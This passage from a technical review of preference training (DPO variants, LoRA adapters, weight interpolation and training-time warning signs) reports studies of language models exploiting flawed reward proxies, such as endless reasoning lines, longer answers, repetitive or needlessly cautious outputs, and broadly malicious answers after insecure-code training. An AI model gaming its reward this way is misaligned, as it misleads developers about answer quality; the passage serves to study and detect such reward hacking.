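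The chi-squared divergence bounds how much less accurate a reward model can be on a new policy's answers than on the reference policy's, so a penalty of that size can cancel the reward model's possible overestimate. InferenceTimePessimism, the best-of-n variant described earlier, also lets an answer's probability grow only in proportion to its reward.

In the four-answer example, with the same β and the same mistaken reward, the probability of the safe answer rises to 72% and that of the bad one to only 26%. The average true reward is 0.36, slightly above its starting value. A larger β would also have protected DPO here, but the researchers proved that in a more elaborate example no β gives DPO a comparable result.

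They tested the method on Reddit summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. These are win rates at the end of runs of different lengths, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Epochs | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

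At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between DPO and chi-squared regularization is within the margin of error. The difference grows with longer training, and at β = 0.005 DPO collapses while chi-squared regularization hardly changes. Chi-squared regularization still lost 8.5 points between one and four epochs at β = 0.05, so it slows overoptimization but does not stop it.

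Lowering a rejected answer's probability is about as easy under this loss as under DPO's, because r + log r behaves like log r when r is small. The published algorithm therefore clips the compared difference at a fixed limit, beyond which the slope is zero. Setting that limit requires assuming a range for the true reward. The best theoretical β also depends on how well the data cover the target policy, which developers don't know. A β chosen without this knowledge still gives a guarantee, but the number of comparisons needed grows with C² instead of C.

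### When other models wrote the answers

The chi-squared guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the answers that the judges compared. Developers often break this assumption by training on datasets such as the popular UltraFeedback, which contains answers from many models, including GPT-4. They can't compute how likely those models were to generate those answers.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) shows chi-squared regularization failing in a test with three answers. The best answer made up 93% of the data, but the reference policy almost never gave it. Because of that rarity, the regularization discounted the answer's high estimated reward, despite strong evidence for it, and training settled on a poor answer.

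Their method, PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), measures uncertainty by disagreement instead. It has three steps:

1. Divide the preference pairs into equal parts with no overlap.
2. Train a separate LoRA adapter on each part, with a DPO loss shifted so that each pair needs a slightly smaller margin.
3. Give each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the adapted models assigns to it.

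Suppose one ensemble member gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and another gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. If we ignore a correction that PEPO applies for each prompt, the lowest probabilities for the three answers are 50%, 10% and 5%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 77%, 15% and 8%. B and C both end up unlikely because each has a low probability under one of the members.

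Summing the lowest values over all possible texts is infeasible, but sampling doesn't require the sum. The program draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest value any member gives that answer, divided by the value from the member that produced it. In the example, it accepts 65% of draws. The more the members disagree, the more draws it needs, so the large experiments used a faster approximation that combines the members token by token.

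The researchers trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. PEPO's rose and levelled off, with two adapters for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. More adapters made the smaller models worse, because each adapter then saw less data. At their best epochs the methods compared as follows:

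| Model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's guarantee covers only the tabular case, in which the model learns each prompt separately. The number of comparisons it requires grows with the number of possible prompts and with the square of the number of possible answers, so the bound is too large to be useful for real text.

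Training PEPO's adapters on separate data also removes only part of the error. The adapters all share the same frozen model, so they can make the same mistakes, as the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did.

PEPO's practical drawback is that it needs several adapters to generate each answer. The developer also can't save the result as one model, so PEPO suits the last stage of training rather than an intermediate one.

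### Stopping the slide directly

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) studied displacement directly in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They proved that DPO's loss also solves a second, less sensible problem, in which the penalty for moving away from the reference model applies only to answers in the dataset. In that problem, if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high an estimated reward, the best policy cuts every answer in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability.

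The 37% is 1/e, the ratio r at which the function behind the KL divergence, r log r, is lowest. For the chi-squared method, that ratio is about 57%. A method avoids forcing a decrease only if its function is lowest at a ratio of 1 or higher. SquaredPO therefore uses (log r)²/2, which is lowest at exactly 1.

SquaredPO compares (log r)/r for the two answers where DPO compares log r, with r being an answer's probability divided by its reference probability. This is equivalent to DPO with a separate β for each answer, equal to β/r. If a chosen answer falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its effective β is ten times as large, which pushes its probability back up. The change also limits how far a pair can move. With β = 0.01 and the chosen answer unchanged, the modeled probability that the chosen answer is preferred reaches 99% once the rejected answer has fallen to 1% of its reference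 probability, a log-ratio margin of 4.6. DPO needs a margin of 460. The loss also stops pushing a chosen answer's probability up once it reaches e (about 2.7) times its reference probability.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on Reddit summaries for four epochs with either DPO or SquaredPO. Of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. On average, chosen answers still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO.

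GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the starting model, giving these win rates:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO is very stable, but its 51% win rate is barely better than not training at all. The experiment shows that SquaredPO prevents damage in a setting where even DPO's best checkpoint gained almost nothing, but not whether it is equally stable when a large improvement is possible. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so its peak might be higher with other settings. Their condition on the function's lowest point is necessary but not sufficient, so a loss can meet it and still displace the chosen answers.

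### Moving the reference

TR-DPO replaces the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals, much like the reference resets that helped in online reinforcement learning. It was proposed to reduce overoptimization. But each replacement resets every margin to zero, which restores the slope of the DPO loss to its starting size. Even with a loss that has a fixed target margin, such as IPO's 1/(2β), training starts toward that target again from the new reference. After five completed rounds, the margin measured from the original model could be about five times 1/(2β).

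Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, object that replacing the reference policy on a schedule, rather than when needed, can add KL divergence without a matching improvement. They keep the original reference policy and adjust β separately for each pair. At each step, their method mixes the outputs of the current model and the reference policy to estimate what the model would do if β were slightly smaller or larger. It lowers β for a pair if a smaller value would separate the two answers better, and raises it if a larger value would. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

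In tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this rule gave a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than TR-DPO. But it adjusts β according to how well the model separates pairs in the training data, which the DPO loss also rewards. It doesn't detect a fall in the quality of new answers, and β can drift a long way over a run. For example, a hundred consecutive reductions of 1% would cut β by 63%.

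### How much the choice of loss matters

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats DPO. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, suspected that uneven tuning explained many of these results. They trained the same starting models on the same data with eight losses, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. The main tests used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on summaries and general instructions. Further tests used Mistral and, for mathematics, Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. After tuning, every other loss performed about as well as DPO or worse.

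The remaining difference was between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, such as DPO or IPO, depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's separately. Pairwise losses generally performed better, mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Cal-DPO, a pointwise loss, sets a fixed target for the chosen answer's log-ratio, which should prevent displacement, but it did no better than DPO. This is some evidence against the view that displacement is DPO's central fault.

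Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test chi-squared regularization, PEPO or SquaredPO. They also compared each loss at its best settings, chosen by win rate, so their results show how well each loss performs at its best, not how much it degrades with further training. The Pythia results for chi-squared regularization are consistent with losses differing little at their best and more when over-trained, since the difference at the standard β was 0.7 points after one epoch and 10 points after four. PEPO's lead at its best epoch is an exception, but PEPO combines several models at generation time, so its lead can't be attributed to the loss alone.

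A developer who can measure win rates for dozens of settings probably gains little by replacing DPO. IPO and chi-squared regularization have a better record than DPO when the settings are badly chosen, which matters more to developers who can't test that many. The evidence for both methods comes largely from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters summarizing Reddit posts.

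## Low-rank adapters and weight interpolation

Developers can limit the harm from over-training by changing the loss or by restricting which weights training can change. Many already do the latter with LoRA because it saves memory, and some hope that an adapter with little capacity might also be unable to harm the model much, however long it trains.

### What LoRA restricts

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, and full fine-tuning can change every entry in them. LoRA freezes each matrix W and replaces it in the calculation with:

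W + (α/r) × BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. Training changes only A and B, and the scaling factor α stays fixed. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

The adapter for one matrix has r × (d + k) trainable parameters. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has about 16.8 million entries, the counts are:

| Rank | Trainable parameters | Share of the full matrix |
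|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| 128 | 1,048,576 | 6.25% |

A rank-1 adapter measures one feature of a layer's input and adds one fixed pattern to the layer's output, in proportion to that feature. A rank-8 adapter does this with eight features and eight patterns. The rank therefore limits how many independent changes the adapter can make to a layer, but not how large they are. Doubling every entry of B doubles the adapter's effect and leaves the rank the same. Even a rank-1 adapter can in principle move a model a long way from the reference policy, so choosing a low rank does not cap the KL divergence.

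### Preference training with an adapter

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO and a reward model trained on human preferences. They used rank-8 adapters in the attention layers only, about 0.2% of the model's parameters. They had a panel of language models compare the answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They also had the tested models write short biographies and measured the share of stated facts that were correct.

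| Training | Win rate | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 37.0% | 39.7% |
| PPO on all weights, with a KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% |
| PPO with LoRA and a KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% |
| PPO with LoRA, no penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% |

Dropping the KL penalty did no harm over 100 steps, and PPO with LoRA damaged factual accuracy much less than PPO on all weights. Sun and colleagues suggest that freezing most of the model acts as a restraint, but they could not test this because they lacked the hardware to train all the weights without a penalty. The comparison with the model in the second row is inexact because another team trained that model, for fewer steps.

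Even with the adapter, win rates peaked and then fell. Across checkpoints trained with several penalties, they were highest at a divergence of about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token (10 to 24 nats for a 200-token answer) and dropped significantly beyond that. At step 180, the divergence without a penalty was about six times as large as with the standard penalty.

*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) compares low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on a small scale, using a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on grade-school maths for 300 steps. When all the weights were trained, the reward fell to zero without a KL penalty and ended at 3.0 with one. With a rank-16 adapter, it ended just below 4.0 with or without the penalty. In three model families, the divergence also grew with rank and was about ten times as large at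 ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below.

This result may reflect differences in training speed more than in capacity. The runs appear to share one learning rate, but Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, found that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. At a shared rate, full fine-tuning could be changing the model too fast while LoRA has barely changed it. Rottman and colleagues used one random seed and call their findings preliminary. They also prove an upper limit on the divergence for a simplified one-layer model. The limit rises with rank, but it also rises faster than exponentially with the number of steps, so it is too loose to be useful for a long run.

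### How little capacity reinforcement learning needs

A low rank does not seem to restrain training strongly in reinforcement learning. If it did, it should also prevent the model from learning much, but Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning and worked over a wider range of learning rates. The lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems, with a reward for correct answers, and tuned the learning rate separately for each rank.

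This may be because the rewards carry less information than even a rank-1 adapter can store. A reward that marks an answer right or wrong supplies at most one bit. One of the runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter applied throughout the model has about 3 million parameters, and earlier research found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, which gives the adapter a capacity of roughly 6 million bits. A learned reward model gives finer scores, but even at eight bits per score, the total would be only about 2.6 million bits.

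Supervised training is different because every token of an example answer carries information. On large supervised datasets, low-rank adapters eventually ran out of capacity and learned more slowly than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters in the attention layers alone learned clearly less than adapters in the other layers, even with the same number of parameters. Sun and colleagues used attention-only adapters, so some of the restraint they saw may have come from slower learning.

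*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the adapter much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, shares a few trainable numbers across layers and multiplies them by fixed random matrices. With 13 trainable numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised training reached 83%. Some of the gain may come from formatting, since the untrained model scored 88% on the same problems under a different evaluation setup. Under that setup, training 13 numbers still raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

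These experiments rewarded correct answers, so they had no flawed proxy to exploit. But they strongly suggest that a small adapter can learn an exploit. Exploits such as copying sentences, adding lists and writing longer answers only make a model's existing habits more common, and an adapter that can improve a model's mathematics can probably also teach it to write longer answers.

Reinforcement learning may not use an adapter's full rank. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight Llama and Qwen models with rank-16 adapters on maths problems and measured how evenly each adapter's change was spread over its 16 directions. Under GRPO, the change became concentrated in fewer directions at every learning rate. Under supervised training at moderate learning rates, it began to spread out after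 about 25 steps.

To find the cause, they changed supervised training into GRPO one step at a time. Training on the model's own correct answers made little difference. The concentration appeared once they subtracted the average reward of all the answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does. This subtraction cancels much of what those answers have in common, so the updates depend mainly on how the better answers differ from the worse ones.

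At low learning rates, GRPO also changed the directions faster than supervised training did. A low-rank adapter can therefore replace one direction with another as training continues, even though it can't use many at once. Liu and colleagues did not test overoptimization, but if most of a rank-16 adapter's change lies in a few directions, reducing the rank to 4 probably does little to restrain training.

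### Forgetting old skills

People hope that small adapters are safe, meaning that the model will keep the skills it had and won't exploit the proxy. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, summarize the result as a trade-off in which low-rank adapters tended to gain less skill in the new subject but preserve more of their skill in old ones. The result was similar in robotics, where *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) adapted a trotting policy for a four-legged robot from one physics simulator to another. The robot averaged 7.5 falls or other failures during training with full fine-tuning and none with low-rank adapters, although both used the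 same safety system.

Forgetting, though, seems to depend on the change in the model's behaviour rather than the change in its weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models on a new task, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO had forgotten much less.

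The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting under both methods. It explained 71% of the variation in language models and 96% in a small image-recognition task. In the image task, three measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%. A small change to the weights sometimes caused forgetting, and a large one sometimes did not. (These divergences are averages over the original model's outputs, the reverse of the usual KL penalty. The usual direction predicted almost as well in the image task, at 93%.)

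Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own answers. Each update raises the probability of some answers the model already gives, so among the many ways to solve a task, training tends to find one close to the starting point. They confirmed this on a science question-answering task, where fine-tuning only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on fixed pairs, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

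A low rank should therefore reduce forgetting only to the extent that it keeps the KL divergence small. It may do so in a short run, as Rottman and colleagues found. But the connection is indirect, and developers can measure the divergence itself.

### Exploiting the proxy

Staying close to the original model protects old skills, but it protects against a flawed proxy only if the flaw appears far from the original. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* illustrates this with a toy calculation, in which a model has five possible outputs and starts with a true reward of 0.31. One version of training can choose any probabilities for the outputs, while a restricted version can adjust only a single number within fixed limits.

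In one case, the proxy overrates two bad outputs that are rare at the start. Unrestricted training raises the true reward to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, while restricted training ends at 0.60. In the other case, the proxy overrates a bad output that is already common, and restricted training reaches a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of 0.04, far worse than no training. Restricting the policy helped only when the exploit was hard to reach. LoRA is looser than this restriction because it doesn't limit the size of the change.

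The most direct test with language models is a 2026 Stanford course project, Gernitis's *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO. A learned reward model scored each line of reasoning for plausibility without access to the correct answer. The project tested adapters of rank 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 as well as full fine-tuning, with three seeds each and a KL penalty in every run.

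Accuracy rose from 37.5% to a peak of 46% to 51%, usually within 20 to 40 steps. By steps 60 to 80 it had fallen to zero at every rank and under full fine-tuning. The models had learned to write more and more lines of reasoning, until they reached the length limit without giving an answer. When the reward was a check of the final answer, accuracy held at about 52%, again with no clear effect of rank.

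This proxy was unusually easy to exploit because the training procedure added up the scores of all the remaining lines, so longer answers could earn more. Gernitis found that the sums also produced updates up to nine times the normal size, and that this instability began before the answers grew long. The collapse was therefore more abrupt than the gradual decline that Gao and colleagues measured, but a rank-1 adapter still did not prevent it.

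Limited capacity might even make a model more likely to learn a crude shortcut. Drake and Eberstadt used supervised training to teach a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. After training with a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of its answers were coherent but harmful or malicious, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. They suggest that becoming generally malicious is a shortcut that lowers the loss, and that a model with more capacity can learn the narrow habit instead. The same effect may explain why small models trained with DPO rely on answer length. But the contrast depended on the data. When the training examples were openly harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning also produced broad misbehaviour, in about 19% of answers.

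Some evidence, however, suggests that a low rank can reduce the damage from errors in the training signal. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that estimate the value of an agent's actions. In a small example, a network that learned from the true values did best when all its weights could be trained, while rank 1 did best when the network had to learn from its own imperfect estimates. But those estimates improve as the network learns, whereas a fixed reward model makes the same mistake every time, and even a small adapter can learn a consistent mistake.

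High ranks can also fail because training becomes unstable, which is a separate problem from overoptimizing the proxy. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard maths problems, with an exact check of the answers and no KL penalty. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128. Larger batches did not help, and made rank 64 collapse too. Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such collapse on similar problems. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to a combination of batch size, number of updates and learning-rate schedule. These results favour low ranks when there is no time to tune those settings.

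No study appears to have measured how the gold reward changes over a long run at different ranks, with a reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs and a well-tuned learning rate for each rank. Until one does, a low rank alone is not a good reason to train longer.

### Turning the update down afterwards

LoRA has another property that makes over-training less costly. Because it stores the change separately from the original weights, a developer can reduce the change after training. The general method is *weight interpolation*, which keeps the weights from the start and end of training and combines them:

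start + λ × (end − start)

At λ = 0 this is the starting model, and at λ = 1 it is the fully trained one. It works for any fine-tuned model whose starting weights are still available. With LoRA, the developer only has to multiply BA by λ. (Multiplying both A and B by λ would scale the change by λ².)

The developer can choose λ after training and change it even after release, as with n in best-of-n, but an interpolated model needs to generate only one answer per prompt. It also takes less compute to run than decoding-time realignment, the earlier method for revising β, which needs both models.

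When the weight changes are small, the two methods give similar results. Each log-probability then shifts by roughly λ times its full amount, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The KL divergence is roughly proportional to λ², so halving λ reduces a divergence of 40 nats to about 10. The distance d in Gao and colleagues' curves is therefore roughly proportional to λ.

Suppose a reinforcement learning run has gone to twice the distance of the peak. If quality along the interpolation line follows the same curve as quality during training, then:

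| λ | Distance relative to the peak | Share of peak gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 85% |

The best-known evidence that interpolation works in preference training is Google DeepMind's *WARP* (Ramé et al., 2024), which averages weights at three stages. During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty pulls the policy toward a running average of its own weights. *WARP* then merges several separately trained policies into one. Finally, it moves the merged policy partway back toward the starting weights and begins another round from there. In tests with Gemma models, policies interpolated between the merged and starting weights had a higher reward at a given KL divergence than checkpoints from an ordinary run.

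That reward came from a learned reward model, so the interpolated models may also be exploiting its errors. Elastic Reset, which also averages weights, offers some independent support, because the training reward in its translation experiment did not measure the English it preserved.

With interpolation, a developer still has to choose λ, just as they would otherwise have to choose a stopping point. The proxy reward can't guide that choice if it keeps rising all the way to λ = 1. But interpolation makes the options easier to explore, since a developer can produce models at λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in minutes and have people compare their answers.

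The line between the starting and final weights may also miss the best model. Suppose a run first teaches a useful skill and only then an exploit. Let s be the amount of skill and e the amount of exploit, each between 0 and 1, and let quality be s(2 − s) − e². Quality rises to 1 once the skill is learned, then falls back to 0 once the exploit is learned too. If s and e both equal λ at a fraction λ of the way along the line, quality there is 2λ − 2λ², which is never more than 0.5. Interpolating back toward the start reduces the skill along with the exploit, so it can't match a checkpoint saved between the two phases, which would have quality 1.

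The average of two separately trained LoRA updates is (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)/2, which can have up to twice the original rank. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately and then multiplying them gives a different result, with cross terms such as B₁A₂ that neither run trained. Averaging works best when the runs made different mistakes. An exploit that every run learned will survive in the average, just as an error shared by every member of a reward model ensemble survives in their mean score.

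## Warning signs that can be measured during training

Saved checkpoints and weight interpolation let a developer go back after over-training, but someone first has to notice that quality has fallen. A warning sign is useful if it needs no gold reward and changes at about the time quality peaks. It also should not appear while a run is still improving, which researchers test less often. Unlike forecasts of reward hacking, which developers make before a run, these signs come from the run itself. Several need almost no extra computation because training already produces the numbers.

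### Proxy reward and training loss

Every training system logs the average proxy reward of recent answers. This average keeps rising after answer quality peaks, so its level can't mark the peak. It may jump when the model finds an exploit, because exploits can spread quickly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a language-model judge and studied six runs in which the model learned to exploit them. In five of the runs, the exploit became at least 40% more common in the 100 steps after it took hold. In the sixth, it spread much more slowly. A model that learns something useful can also gain reward quickly, so a jump is at most a reason to read some answers. A drop in the proxy reward is no clearer, since a KL controller that reacts late can cause one.

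DPO's training loss keeps falling both before and after the peak, so it does not show when to stop. The training loss is even less informative in online reinforcement learning. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt, so the positive and negative terms largely cancel and the loss stays near zero whether or not the answers are improving. The gradient norm is a more promising warning sign, because it rose as reward hacking began in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with a weak judge.

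### Validation loss in DPO

In Barla and colleagues' DPO runs with UltraFeedback, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs was not the one with the highest win rate. They measured win rates after every epoch by having a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model compare the checkpoint's answers to 805 prompts with the starting model's answers. Higher validation losses tended to go with better win rates, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss, as in supervised learning, would probably have stopped while the answers were still improving. Each run used a single random seed, but the mismatch appeared in all three of the training curves they plotted.

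One likely reason is that the loss depends on confidence as well as ranking. Suppose a model ranks 70% of the held-out pairs correctly, with β × margin equal to 1 on those pairs and −1 on the rest. The average loss is 0.61, below the 0.69 of an untrained model. If training then triples every margin without changing any rankings, the average loss rises to 0.95, because the loss on the wrongly ranked pairs increases far more than the loss on the correct pairs decreases. The model's own answers may have improved meanwhile.

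The share of pairs a model ranks correctly doesn't depend on its confidence, but it is only weakly linked to the quality of new answers. The gap between chosen and rejected answers is no better a guide. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured that gap on held-out pairs throughout training. The models with the widest gaps were usually not the best ones, and with DPO and IPO a very wide gap could coincide with falling quality after about 1,000 steps.

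### Entropy and probability of the top tokens

Shi and colleagues looked for a better sign in the probabilities that the model gives to its next token. They took the ten most likely tokens at each position and computed two numbers. The *top-token probability mass* is the total probability of the ten. The *entropy* measures how evenly the probability is spread among them:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy is 0.72 bits if one of the ten has 91% of their combined probability and the other nine have 1% each, and 3.32 bits if all ten are equally likely.

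DPO usually makes the chosen answers less likely. At first, their tokens hold most of the probability among the ten most likely tokens, so lowering them evens out the distribution and raises the entropy. Once other tokens overtake them, further training concentrates probability on those tokens and the entropy falls. With only two competing tokens, the entropy is 0.72 bits when the chosen answer's token has 80% of the probability, 1 bit at 50%, and 0.72 bits again at 20%. Entropy therefore peaks roughly when the chosen answer's tokens stop being the most likely.

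Shi and colleagues tested two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using three losses: DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's. They tried six settings of each loss and trained for at most one epoch. They estimated quality on 433 prompts with a closed reward model that ranked first on RewardBench, a test of reward models. With DPO and IPO, the entropy often began to fall at about the same time as the estimated quality.

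With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while quality fell. The warning sign was instead a drop in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. As that total falls, sampling picks unlikely tokens more often, which can make a model switch languages in the middle of an answer. Developers therefore have to track both measures, because a steady rise in entropy is reassuring only if the top ten tokens' total probability doesn't fall.

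Counting distinct words and phrases across the model's answers, a simpler measure of variety, would have missed the problem. When Shi and colleagues did this for DPO and IPO, the count kept rising after the entropy had reversed direction, partly because the answers included irrelevant or nonsensical text.

They propose stopping a run once the entropy falls below a threshold, but did not test one. The signal also tracks only one kind of quality. Models that kept the probability of the chosen answers higher did better on two sets of trivia questions, so factual recall may already be declining while entropy and overall quality are still rising. In online reinforcement learning, answers can lose variety early in training, so a fall in entropy there does not mark the same turning point.

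### Outliers in a compressed representation

The entropy of the next token has no direct connection to what the answer says. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looks for unusual answers with a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from those numbers alone. InfoRM's training includes a penalty to limit information in those numbers that doesn't help predict human preferences.

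Before the run, the developer computes these lists for many answers from the starting model and records their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The distance of a new answer with list s is then:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², measures how far an answer's list of numbers is from the starting model's average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose the list has two numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first adds 0.25 to D², while the same shift in the second adds 25. If the starting model's lists follow a normal distribution, only 1% of its answers would have a D² above 9.2 in this two-number case, so an answer with the second shift counts as an outlier. The warning sign is the share of the current model's answers above the 1% limit, which Miao and colleagues call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

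They tested it on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled the trained models' answers to prompts from 15 datasets, marking an answer as hacked if it was severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or largely off topic. The hacked answers lay much further from the starting distribution than the others. During training with an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

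Miao and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B with PPO against an ordinary reward model and used the outlier share to stop the run early. On both AlpacaFarm instructions and a set of helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 judged the resulting model substantially better than the one from the full run, and also better than a model trained with a hand-tuned KL penalty. This is the most direct evidence for any of the signals here, because it tests the decision a developer has to make. But it covers only one model and two sets of prompts, and the reported test leaves out the harmlessness prompts, on which hacking was more common.

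The method needs InfoRM's compressed representation, because the outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal features were scattered and included many normal answers. Simpler distance measures failed to separate hacked answers from normal ones even in InfoRM's representation. A developer with an ordinary reward model therefore has to train a second one just for monitoring, although checking answers with it afterwards takes little compute.

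Some exploits would probably escape this measure. For example, the copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment would look familiar, so the share of outliers might barely change even as copying became dominant. An answer can also be unlike the starting model's because it is better. The 1% limit isn't an exact false-alarm rate, because the researchers removed unusual answers from the starting sample to make it look more normal. That shrinks the spread and probably pushes some ordinary answers over the limit.

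### Rewards on the questions the model finds hardest

Online reinforcement learning also logs the reward and probability of every answer, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, combine the two into a score for each checkpoint. The idea is that good and bad checkpoints both solve the easy questions, so only the hard ones tell them apart. The calculation has four steps:

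1. Collect the questions from the last 100 training steps before the checkpoint, each with its eight sampled answers.
2. Compute the model's uncertainty about each question, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of an answer, averaged again over the eight answers.
3. Keep the most uncertain few percent of the questions.
4. Average the rewards on those questions, and prefer the checkpoint with the highest average.

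They trained three models with up to 1 billion parameters on each of three sets of maths problems, saving ten checkpoints per run and repeating every run with three seeds. They tested the selected checkpoints on four maths benchmarks, giving 12 combinations of model and benchmark for each training set. Among five selection methods, choosing by the score gave the best checkpoint, or tied for best, in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 combinations for the three training sets. The runner-up did so in 4, 2 and 3. Choosing by average reward on held-out problems required extra computation, but for one training set it was the best method in none of the 12 combinations.

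Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. One benchmark has only a few dozen problems, so one more correct answer adds at least two points. The score is also noisy. A window of 100 steps with eight questions each contains 800 questions, and the most uncertain 3% are only 24. The researchers report that a ten-step window works about as well, but 3% of that window is two or three questions. They also chose the percentage for each model by its accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four test benchmarks, so the results on that benchmark are somewhat inflated.

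A more serious limitation for preference training is that the rewards in these experiments came from checking answers to maths problems. The checkpoints differed because training was unstable, not because the models had learned to exploit a proxy. With a flawed reward model, the score would favour whichever checkpoint earned the most proxy reward on hard prompts, where exploits may spread most easily because few good answers compete with them. A model that has become confident in an exploit would also drop out of the uncertain group. The score is a reasonable way to choose among checkpoints when the reward is trustworthy, but no experiment supports using it against overoptimization.

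### Length and repetition

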